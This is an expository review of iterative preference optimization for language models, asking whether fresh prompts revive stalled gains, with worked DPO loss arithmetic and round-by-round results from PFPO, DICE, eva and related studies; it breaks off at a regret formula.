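# Whether new prompts restart stalled iterative preference optimization

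## How iterative preference optimization works and why it stalls

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge of some kind ranks them, and training raises the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Researchers use it late in training, on models that already follow instructions, to make them more helpful in conversation or more accurate on problems with checkable answers.

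The data is cheap because nobody has to write model answers, and in many versions nobody has to rank them either. But the gains usually run out. The first round tends to bring most of the improvement, later rounds add less, and after two to four rounds the scores on held-out tests stop rising or start to fall, which researchers call a plateau. An obvious remedy is to change the prompts, since the model has seen the old ones several times and may have learned all it can from them. Whether this should work depends on why the gains run out, which could have several causes.

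### One round, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. One round, which many papers call an iteration, goes as follows.

1. The current policy produces several responses to each prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ.
2. A judge scores each response. The judge may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which response people would prefer), a language model with instructions to give marks, or a verifier, meaning a program that checks whether the answer is correct.
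3. The experimenter takes two responses to the same prompt and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected. This is a preference pair.
4. The policy trains on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO).
5. The trained policy replaces the old one, and the next round begins at step 1, on the same prompts or on others.

Methods differ in how they build preference pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16 responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of a set of maths problems with known answers, then formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution.

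### The DPO loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023 as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method the policy maximizes the score from a reward model and pays a penalty for straying from a reference model. The problem has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, with $\pi^*$ the best possible policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt, the prompt term cancels. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and the training step needs only pairs:

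$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $s(y)$ is the stand-in for the reward of response $y$.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
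- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same response under the reference model, which stays frozen during the round.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference. Pang and colleagues used 0.1 on grade-school maths.
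- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start of a round, the policy and the reference are usually the same model. Both ratios are then 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139$, and the loss drops to 0.626.

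The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it also falls when both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected response's probability drops more. Pang and colleagues saw this happen with plain DPO, which lowered the probability of correct solutions. To directly raise the probability of the chosen response, they added a second term to the loss, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ divided by the length of the response. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 1. After one round, the model scored 73.1% on their maths test with the extra term and 61.8% without it.

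Two properties of the loss affect later rounds. First, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference for the next, so the loss starts again from 0.693 and nothing in it keeps the policy close to the model from two rounds ago. Second, the push on the weights from each pair is proportional to $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the direction that makes the chosen response more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two responses are almost the same text, these directions almost cancel. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about distributions: DPO gets little useful signal when the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly identical ones.

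### How many prompts still yield a pair

Where a verifier marks each response simply right or wrong, a prompt yields a pair only if the samples include at least one of each. Let $p$ be the pass rate, the share of sampled solutions to a problem that are correct. With $N$ independent samples, the chance that a prompt is usable is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
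|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable with 10 samples | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Usable with 30 samples | 0.26 | 0.96 | >0.999 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

When the policy solves a prompt half the time, ten samples almost always give a preference pair. Once it solves the prompt 99% of the time, ten samples give a pair only about one time in ten, and the rest of the time the sampling compute is wasted. Tripling the number of samples raises the chance of a pair to only about a quarter.

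A fixed prompt set may not lose signal at first, because the curve is symmetric and hard prompts enter the useful range as easy ones leave it. If half of 1,000 prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have 0.01, about 547 are usable with ten samples each. If training raises the two pass rates to 0.9 and 0.1, about 651 are usable. The count returns to 547 at 0.99 and 0.5, then falls to around 370 at 0.99 and 0.9, and to fewer than 100 when both groups reach 0.99. The supply of usable prompts can therefore grow for a round or two and then collapse, and how soon depends on how difficulty is distributed across the set. Prompts that the policy never solves contribute nothing at any stage unless the experimenter supplies a correct answer from elsewhere.

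When a reward model is the judge, every prompt keeps producing a pair, because one of 16 responses always has the highest score and another the lowest. But the reward gap, the difference between those two scores, can shrink, and as it does, the label depends more on the judge's errors. A prompt set can therefore stop being useful for training while still producing as many pairs as before.

### Plateaus in three experiments

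Pang and colleagues give the clearest round-by-round record for a fixed prompt set. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the same problems in every round. This Meta model is about ten times the size of the 7 to 9 billion parameter models used in most such experiments. The verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one. They ran the method separately on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

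| Test accuracy, % | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 55,000–60,000 throughout |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – | about 75,000 throughout |

On GSM8K the gains were 17.5 points, then 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign of an upper limit on learning, "especially as we are iterating across a fixed number of prompts". The ARC results seem to fit the arithmetic above. Wrong answers became scarce, and by the third round the number of pairs had fallen by three quarters, even though the team had raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random. If each usable question gave its full quota of 20 pairs, about 1,000 of the 7,700 training questions were usable in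 round one and about 250 in round three. The last gain on ARC, half a point on a test of 1,172 questions, amounts to six questions.

Exhaustion explains the other two tasks less well. On MATH, the policy still failed most test problems and the supply of pairs held steady, yet the gains shrank from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then 0.9. The supply also held steady on GSM8K, partly because the team again raised the temperature for the later rounds, capped the number of pairs at 60,000, and added the human-written solution to the correct responses so that no problem dropped out for being too hard. On both tasks, the policy learned less from the pairs in later rounds. It may have partly memorized the problems, which new prompts would fix, but the experiment didn't test new prompts.

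The paper does test whether a second round helps only because it adds data. Training for one round on twice as many pairs gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. So at that stage, the old prompts were still useful, provided the updated policy generated new answers to them.

Chen and colleagues studied open-ended instructions, where no verifier is available. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and scores responses with that model's own implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, minus a length penalty. They measured progress by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with reference responses. Length control corrects for the tendency of such judges to favour long answers. With both starting models, the third round erased most of the gain from the first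 two. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 12.69% to 19.03% and then 20.71%, before falling to 14.02%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it rose from 18.20% to 25.08% and then 27.55%, before falling to 20.61%.

They used the same prompts in every round and suggested that different prompts each time could reduce the drop, but they did not test this. The judge is another possible cause, since each round's judge is a by-product of the previous round's training and inherits its mistakes. On 500 pairs from the first round, it agreed with GPT-4o, a stronger outside model, 69.8% of the time. In a second version of the experiment, the model scored its own responses from 0 to 5. Results also fell in round three on the Llama model (21.80% to 16.86%) and had been falling since round two on Zephyr. This version used the same fixed prompts with a different judge, so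 its decline weakly supports the prompt hypothesis. But both judges came from the model being trained, so the judge could still be the cause.

Training again on old responses is worse than generating new responses to old prompts. When Chen and colleagues ran a second round of DPO on the original offline pairs, Zephyr fell from 13.40% to 4.96%, far below where it had started, while the Llama model barely moved. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that extra epochs (further passes over the first round's data) brought no significant gain for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Three rounds with fresh responses raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and then 50.5%.

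The extra epochs reused the old responses along with the old prompts, so that null result doesn't prove that prompts stop being useful after one pass. Those responses also didn't come from the policy, because the first round used the two best-ranked answers from Nectar, a public dataset. The later rounds drew their prompts from the same dataset but had new responses, new scores from a 34-billion-parameter reward model, an updated reference and a new penalty on length. Any of these could explain the difference. The experiment does show that a policy can still be improving rapidly in round three, when DICE was already getting worse, so it seems unlikely that three rounds exhaust prompts as a rule.

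### Rival explanations

**Exhausted prompts.** Prompts may stop helping for three reasons. A prompt may be too easy, so that it yields no preference pair or only a trivial one. The policy may have memorized it, so that success on it no longer carries over to other problems. Or the policy may have already learned the most useful techniques that the prompts call for. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs, using a fixed set of theorems and the proof checker Lean as verifier. The model's score for shortening proofs was 0.265, 0.318, 0.330 and 0.299 over four rounds, and its scores for two other goals peaked in rounds two and three. The paper interprets this as saturation, meaning that the policy has learned the common, high-yield rewrites and later rounds turn up fewer new ones. If so, new theorems would help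 if they called for different rewrites, but not much otherwise.

Some systems plateau even though their prompts change. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the model write new instructions in every round, but its responses kept getting longer. They say this prevented further improvement with more rounds. Self-play systems, which write new problems in every round, also plateau.

A **saturated judge** is one whose scores no longer separate the responses that the policy now produces. Chen and colleagues suspected that the 0-to-5 scores in their comparison experiment were too coarse to separate good responses. *BideDPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, reports steady improvement through round three and a slight decline in round four. It suggests that the generator may have begun to fit the quirks of the automated scorer, and that the better and worse images in a pair may have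 become hard to tell apart.

A judge may also reliably separate responses by the wrong feature, such as length. When Liu and colleagues left out their length penalty, three rounds of training produced a raw win rate of 57.6% but a length-controlled win rate of 45.5%, with responses nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Depending on the test, this kind of failure can look like a plateau or like continued progress. But a bad judge can't be the only cause of stalling, because gains also shrank with exact answer-matching on GSM8K and with the Lean checker, both of which apply the same standard every round. Answer-matching is still imperfect, since it accepts bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

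DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and training on a policy's own best answers tends to reduce that contrast by making its responses more alike. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that over successive rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% to 76% while their diversity fell rapidly. Shen and colleagues found that the average similarity between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair was 0.64 when other models had written them and 0.86 when the policy itself had. These figures compare two sources of responses at one moment, so they don't show similarity rising from round to round, but they do show why the problem is acute for self-generated data. Shen and colleagues argue that such similar pairs are hard for a reward model to rank correctly. When it can't tell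 the responses apart, it labels the pair wrongly about as often as correctly, and training on those labels is worse than leaving the pair out.

A policy can reach diminishing returns without its responses to different inputs becoming alike. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), where a model learns to describe another network's internal activity in words, up to six rounds of DPO brought large early gains and small later ones. Responses to different inputs stayed distinct throughout, but repetition within each response increased.

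**Drift of the reference model.** Each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, so an error learned in one round also shifts the baseline for later training. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by changing the reference to a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. With plain iterative DPO, the length-controlled win rate against a small GPT-4.1 model fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. It reached 38.8% with the learned weights and 31.6% with an unweighted average.

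In each round, the policy answered the same 12,000 training prompts, and a reward model scored the new responses. The recovery happened without any new prompts, which is evidence against stale prompts as the cause of round-three declines.

However, Fu and Xue by default swapped the chosen and rejected labels on a random 10% of pairs to imitate noisy data. They also report results without swaps on another measure, the win rate against the model before preference training. On this measure, plain iterative DPO rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9% without swaps, but with 10% of labels swapped it rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7%. Label noise, passed on through the reference, turned the rise into a fall. With clean labels, the merged reference still did better, reaching 70.8% in round three, so the moving reference seems to do some harm of its own. When half or more of the labels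 were wrong, merging no longer prevented a decline.

Freezing the reference at the original model doesn't solve the problem either. *Building Math Agents* directly compares the two approaches and finds that updating the reference every round works much better than keeping it fixed. Updating lets the policy move further from the original model, but the policy loses diversity as it does.

These explanations overlap, and some of the problems they describe probably cause others. As pass rates rise, the responses to a prompt become more alike, so the judge makes more mistakes. The policy learns from those mistakes, which then carry over into the reference model. Chen and colleagues' judge disagreed with GPT-4o on about three pairs in ten, and Fu and Xue produced a fall in round three with only one wrong label in ten. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o is sometimes wrong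 and a judge's errors aren't random swaps, but label noise seems at least as likely as the fixed prompts to explain the DICE decline. The overlap also means that a rise after a change of prompts is, on its own, weak evidence that the old prompts were exhausted. New prompts on which the policy is less certain will yield more varied responses and easier decisions for the judge either way.

### Comparisons that would isolate the prompts

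To find out whether new prompts restart progress, an experimenter would take one policy at its plateau and train three copies for one more round:

- on the old prompts, with newly sampled responses;
- on new prompts of the same difficulty;
- on new prompts that are harder.

All three copies must use the same judge, reference model, number of samples per prompt and total compute. Compute is best measured in generated and trained tokens, because harder problems tend to produce longer responses. If the first copy improves as much as the others, another round of training was enough. If the second improves more than the first, the difference would be the effect of novelty, and if the third improves more than the second, that difference would be the effect of difficulty. If none of them improves, the more likely causes are the judge, the reference model or the limits of the policy itself.

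Old and new prompts can be matched for difficulty using either the original model or the current policy. If the two sets were equally hard for the original model, the policy will probably find the old prompts easier after three rounds of training on them. The new prompts then produce more usable pairs, so their advantage reflects both their novelty and the larger number of pairs. If the sets are instead matched on the current policy's pass rate, they produce pairs at about the same rate, and any remaining difference is closer to the effect of novelty alone. Both comparisons would be worth running. Comparing the current policy's pass rates on old and new prompts that were equally hard for the original model also tests for memorization, and it needs no further training.

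The experimenter must also choose how many preference pairs each copy of the model trains on. Giving every copy the same number tests how much a pair from each source improves the model. If each copy instead uses all the pairs it can find, the experiment answers the practical question of how much improvement each source yields from a fixed sampling budget. Gains near a plateau are often a point or less, so each arm needs several runs with different random seeds.

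None of the experiments above includes the second or third arm. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) comes closer. It used about 160,000 prompts per round from successive parts of one large maths collection, and on a smaller collection it reused the same prompts every round until improvement stopped. But the two collections also differ in size and content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts.

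## New maths problems in every round: the PFPO experiment

A verifier can't mark solutions to a maths problem without the answer, and answers are expensive to collect, which is one reason experimenters reuse old problems. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, by Fangkai Jiao and colleagues (2024), uses answers supplied by the policy instead. The team could therefore give an 8-billion-parameter model about 160,000 new problems in each of five rounds, and the model's score on the MATH test rose every round. A second model, trained on the same problems in every round, stopped improving on MATH in the third.

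### The majority answer as a label

PFPO stands for pseudo-feedback preference optimization. The policy generates 10 or 16 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The feedback is "pseudo" because nobody has checked that answer. The team then builds preference pairs as if the answer were known to be correct.

The majority vote works when a policy's mistakes lead to many different answers. Suppose 40% of its solutions are right. If the other 60% are spread over a dozen different answers, the most common answer is almost always correct. But if they all share one wrong answer, that answer wins a vote among 16 samples about 72% of the time and ties another 14%. When it wins, the correct solutions become the rejected ones, and DPO trains the policy away from them.

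In practice the labels seem good enough to learn from. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), and compared it with training on true answers. After two rounds, a Llama-3 8B model scored 63.9% on GSM8K with majority labels and 64.3% with true ones, and 19.7% and 20.3% on MATH. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports an average gain of about 6 points for Qwen2.5 models trained on majority answers, slightly less than with true answers.

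The labels get worse as problems get harder. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, and *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance of the majority being right fell almost linearly with its vote count. To address this, Prasad's team discarded problems where the most common answer had too small a share of the vote. On MATH, raising the minimum share from 10% to 50% cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to 1,800, but accuracy after one round rose from 15.4% to 17.4%. A 70% minimum left only about 700 pairs, and accuracy was 14.8%, barely above the starting model's.

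A new problem that the policy never solves drops out of training if pairs are labelled using true answers. If they are labelled by majority vote, the problem still yields a pair whenever the samples disagree, and the label on that pair is wrong.

### Five new slices and one repeated set

Both models began with the same 500,000 problems, which the team created with GPT-4o's help. They first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions, then did one round of preference training with GPT-4o's answers as labels. Later rounds used majority labels instead.

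The Llama-3.1-8B arm used problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. The team removed problems that appear in the MATH test set and those from which a program could not extract an answer, then split the remaining 790,000 or so into five equal, non-overlapping slices. Mathstral-7B, a maths model from Mistral, trained on all of MathScale-300K in every round. That set contains another 300,000 problems made with the same GPT-4o recipe as the first 500,000. In both arms, the policy wrote new solutions in every round.

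| Test accuracy, % | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, new slice each round** | | | | | | |
| MATH | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.6 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| College Math | 35.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| **Mathstral, same set each round** | | | | | | |
| MATH | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | – | – |
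| GSM8K | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 90.4 | – | – |
| College Math | 41.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 | – | – |

These results support the exhausted-prompts hypothesis less clearly than they first appear to. Over the first two rounds, Mathstral gained 1.9 points on MATH and Llama gained 1.6, even though Mathstral's second round repeated its first set of problems. The models' MATH results diverge only in round three. On GSM8K they diverge in round two, when Mathstral fell by 0.5 points and Llama rose by 1.3. In round three, though, Mathstral, which trained on the repeated set, did marginally better on both GSM8K and College Math, rising by 0.1 on each while Llama fell by 0.1 and 0.3.

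Llama recovered from its slips in rounds four and five. Mathstral had no further rounds in which to recover, because the team's rule for the repeated set was to stop once it saw no significant improvement. The Llama arm also never plateaued, so the experiment could show at most that new problems postpone a plateau, not that they end one.

### Why the gains stop, according to Jiao and colleagues

In an appendix, Jiao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first matches the usable-prompt calculation. More problems become too easy for the policy while the hardest still yield no valid pairs, so each round has fewer of the moderately hard problems from which the policy learns most. New problems would add more of these. Jiao and colleagues state this as a belief and don't report how many moderately hard problems each round had.

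One result from the repeated-set arm suggests that a second pass over the same problems still helped, mostly on questions that the model had found hard. The team picked out the 1,580 MATH test questions that Mathstral, before any preference training, got wrong even with a majority vote over 16 solutions. Accuracy on them was 23.6% after the round with GPT-4o's labels, 24.6% after the first pass over MathScale-300K and 26.7% after the second. The second pass therefore raised the number of correct answers by about 33 in this group, compared with about 40 on the whole test.

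However, the team also tried NuminaMath on Mathstral and saw no improvement, which they attribute to Mathstral having already trained on that collection. If so, the same model learned from new problems but not from ones it had already seen, which would support the hypothesis without a change of base model. But the paper gives no scores for the failed attempt, and the two collections differ in more than whether Mathstral had seen them.

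The second proposed cause is that the pseudo labels stop improving. The round-by-round evidence comes from a parallel coding experiment, where a label is a set of test cases, each pairing a program input with the output that a majority of the policy's programs produce. The team checked the test cases against programs known to be correct and found that 62.7% were valid in the first round and 66.8% in each of the next two. Test cases from GPT-4o's programs were 82.4% valid. Jiao and colleagues infer that once the labels level off, the policy can't collect more correct examples and stops learning.

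The results don't fully support that claim. The coding policy still improved from 18.0% to 19.1% on its main test in the round where validity didn't change, so training on imperfect labels can evidently keep improving a policy for a while. The check also covered only coding problems that were in the training set in every round, so it doesn't show whether labels on new problems are any better.

New problems might help for a reason the appendix doesn't discuss. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop in which a wrong majority answer is rewarded, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. A repeated problem can get stuck in this loop, while a new one has no earlier rewards reinforcing a wrong answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning was much more stable when a fixed early version of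 the model supplied the labels than when the changing policy kept relabelling the problems. If this loop stalled Mathstral, fresh problems would help, but keeping the old problems and freezing their labels would too.

### What else differed between the arms

The two arms differ in base model, dataset and starting score. Mathstral began its rounds at 66.7% on MATH and Llama at 55.0%, so Mathstral may have been closer to its limit. Llama also switched from GPT-4o's synthetic problems to a different collection when its rounds began, while Mathstral kept the same recipe throughout. Any benefit from more varied training data would therefore look like a benefit of new problems.

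The training settings also changed, mostly in the Llama arm. PFPO trains on both whole and partial solutions. It cuts a solution off after a few steps, has the policy complete it three times, and scores the partial solution by how many completions match the label. In Llama's first four rounds, the team sampled 8 partial solutions per problem and accepted one as "chosen" if at least one of its three completions succeeded. In the fifth round, they sampled 32 and required two successes out of three. The weight on the extra term that raises the probability of chosen responses went from 0.2 to 1.0 and back to 0.2, and $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for the last two rounds. The settings listed for Mathstral's first two rounds are identical.

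Such choices can change scores by more than the effect being studied. In the round with GPT-4o's labels, Mathstral scored 66.7% on MATH after training on partial solutions and 63.0% after training on whole solutions alone. This 3.7-point difference is nearly twice Llama's gain between rounds one and five.

The order of training also matters. Mathstral reached 67.8% when it trained first on the 500,000 problems with GPT-4o's labels and then on MathScale-300K with majority labels. It reached 65.2% in the opposite order. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the better labels should come first. But the opposite order also ended on problems that Mathstral had already seen in training to imitate GPT-4o's solutions, so a lack of novelty may explain part of the 2.6-point difference.

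The experiment lacks a control in which a Llama model trains on the first slice of NuminaMath five times, with the same settings as the original run. If the control also reached about 57.8%, the extra rounds would explain the rise. If it stalled at 56.6%, the new slices would be the likely cause, because both runs would have the same model, data source and starting point.

### How much of the difference could be chance

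The MATH test has 5,000 questions. If $p$ is the share a model answers correctly and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 57%, this gives $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43/5000} = 0.0070$, or 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 1 point. Llama's score does not rise by that much in any single round. Its rise of 1.9 points from round one to round five is just under two standard errors, and its rise of 2.8 points from before round one to round five is nearly three.

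This treatment is too pessimistic, because both models answer the same questions. Most of the uncertainty in a single score comes from the luck of which questions are in the test, and that luck affects both models alike. A paired comparison ignores questions where the two models agree. Let $g$ be the share of questions that the later model newly gets right and $l$ the share that it newly gets wrong. The standard error of the improvement is then

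$$\sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the model's result changes on one question in ten between rounds one and five, with 5.95% newly right and 4.05% newly wrong. The improvement is still 1.9 points, but its standard error is 0.45 points instead of 1, so the improvement is about four standard errors from zero. If the result changes on one question in five, the standard error is 0.63 points. Calculating the actual standard error requires question-by-question results, and the paper reports only totals.

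Llama's six MATH scores also rose at every step, which would happen by chance only about once in 720 times if the six models were equally good. So Llama probably did improve, even though no single step is convincing on its own.

The contrast with Mathstral is much weaker. Mathstral dropped 0.4 points, or 20 questions, in round three, while Llama gained 0.4. Even if only one answer in ten switched between right and wrong in each arm, the 0.8-point difference would have a standard error of about 0.6. These figures also don't account for the variation from retraining the same model with another random seed, which could easily be a few tenths of a point.

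### The coding arm: new problems mixed with old

For coding, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and kept the old problems when adding new ones. The first round used the 5,000 training problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The second added 9,000 from Magicoder, and the third another 6,400 from xCodeEval (some dropped out when the team couldn't generate test inputs for them). The policy wrote new programs for both old and new problems. Jiao and colleagues mixed the two because they had too few good coding problems to discard any.

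With the policy's own test cases as labels, accuracy on the APPS test rose from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent contest problems, it rose from 23.4% to 23.7% and then 24.3%. But the training set also roughly quadrupled, so the gains could come from more problems, new problems or more rounds.

The training method also varied, since the second round in this sequence used only whole programs and the others used partial ones too. In a closer comparison from the paper's appendix, with whole programs in both rounds, adding xCodeEval raised the APPS score from 18.0% to 19.2% and left LiveCodeBench at 23.7%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, the main sequence rose from 73.2% to 79.3%, then fell to 73.8%. The team suspects xCodeEval's narrow format caused the fall, but it amounts to only nine exercises.

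An ablation in the same arm shows that accuracy depends on how many test cases are used to judge solutions. The team had about ten synthetic test cases per problem, roughly twice as many as APPS provides. When it cut them to the number APPS provides, first-round accuracy on APPS fell from 17.4% to 14.8%, below the model's score before preference training. This 2.6-point loss is larger than the 1.7-point gain from the next two rounds and 15,400 additional problems.

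### Attempts at the missing control

No published DPO experiment appears to have run the control described above, but Prasad and colleagues came close in 2024. They trained two versions of the same Llama-3 8B base model. One used a fixed set of problems with true answers. The other used those problems plus new ones that a language model wrote for each round, with majority labels.

| Test accuracy, % | Round 1 | Round 2 | Gain |
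|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fixed set | 61.4 | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, new problems added | 63.6 | 66.6 | 3.0 |
| MATH, fixed set | 18.6 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| MATH, new problems added | 19.9 | 20.5 | 0.6 |

The new problems helped in the first round, before any prompts could have gone stale. In the second round, the gain on GSM8K was the same with or without new problems, and on MATH the model trained on the fixed set nearly caught up. This looks more like the benefit of a larger training set than of replacing exhausted prompts, although two rounds may be too few to exhaust the prompts.

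A third round brought minimal gains. Training on preference pairs built from the test problems, without their answers, then brought further gains. Progress restarted after the prompts changed, but a model trained on the test problems may do better on them without getting better at maths.

In later work on reinforcement learning, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested repetition directly. For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with known correct answers. They used GRPO, which rewards each solution according to how it compares with other solutions to the same problem. They varied how often each problem appeared while keeping the total amount of training and the mix of difficulty the same. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no significant harm compared with using each problem once, and clear overfitting appeared only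 at 100 repetitions.

If that carried over to PFPO, three passes over 300,000 problems should be well below the limit, and something else, perhaps the labels, would explain Mathstral's stall. But Tan and colleagues measured progress mainly on 500 held-out problems, where one score has a standard error of about 2 points. Three runs per configuration reduce the noise from training but not the error from using such a small test. They could have missed an advantage for new problems as small as the one in PFPO.

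*Prompt replay* (2026), which also used GRPO, gives weaker support for reusing problems. It brought back problems that the policy solved about half the time, which sped up early progress. With aggressive reuse, the policy plateaued sooner and ended up level with ordinary training.

Iterative DPO may also be able to keep improving models without new prompts. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a version of iterative DPO that encourages more varied solutions improved steadily on MATH for three rounds, while a comparison method lost 0.8 points after its second round. A steady rise like Llama's can therefore have more than one cause. One possible cause is variety among the responses, which PFPO didn't measure.

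## Rewriting prompts where responses differ most: eva

Experimenters who run short of new prompts can make more by rewriting old ones. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, does this with a method called eva. The method selects the prompts on which the policy's responses differ most in quality, has a language model rewrite them, and trains the policy for another round on the rewritten prompts. One such round raised the score of Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter chat model, from 51.6% to 60.1% on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user requests, and a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4.

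That gain is far bigger than the gain from any single round in PFPO. The team also ran several other second rounds from the same starting model, each with a different set of prompts. Comparing them shows roughly how much of the gain came from rewriting, from selection and from simply training again.

### Rewriting in depth and in breadth

The rewriting method, Evol-Instruct, comes from *WizardLM* (2023), which used it to produce data for imitation: one language model made the prompts harder and also wrote the responses that another model learned to copy. Evolving a prompt in depth makes it more demanding. Eva used four operations of this kind:

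- adding a constraint or requirement;
- deepening, which widens the question or takes it further;
- concretizing, which replaces general concepts with specific ones;
- asking for more steps of reasoning.

Evolving in breadth produces a different prompt, to cover more topics and skills. In the template that *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reproduces, the new prompt must be in the same domain as the old one but rarer, with about the same length and complexity. *WizardLM* allows only a small increase in difficulty at each step, because a training set full of extremely complex instructions would harm generalization.

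In an example from Ye and colleagues, eva rewrites a request for a distributed transaction manager (software that coordinates changes across several computers) in C#, with a plan in pseudocode first. The first three rewrites request much the same program in different words, with extras such as comments and unit tests. The fourth sets a new task, which is to produce a flowchart and Java code for managing microservices in the cloud. Some of eva's "new" prompts are therefore close variants of prompts that the policy has already seen.

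The operations also suit some subjects better than others. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that asking for a faster algorithm makes a coding prompt harder but means little in ordinary conversation. It proposes having the rewriting model list ways to make each prompt more complex and then plan the rewrite. Eva instead applied the standard templates to every prompt.

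### Regret and the reward gap

Ye and colleagues describe training as a game between a creator, which supplies prompts, and a solver, which is the policy. They want the creator to find prompts on which the solver has the most room to improve. The usual measure of this is regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would get and the reward that the current policy gets:

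$$\text{Regret}(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

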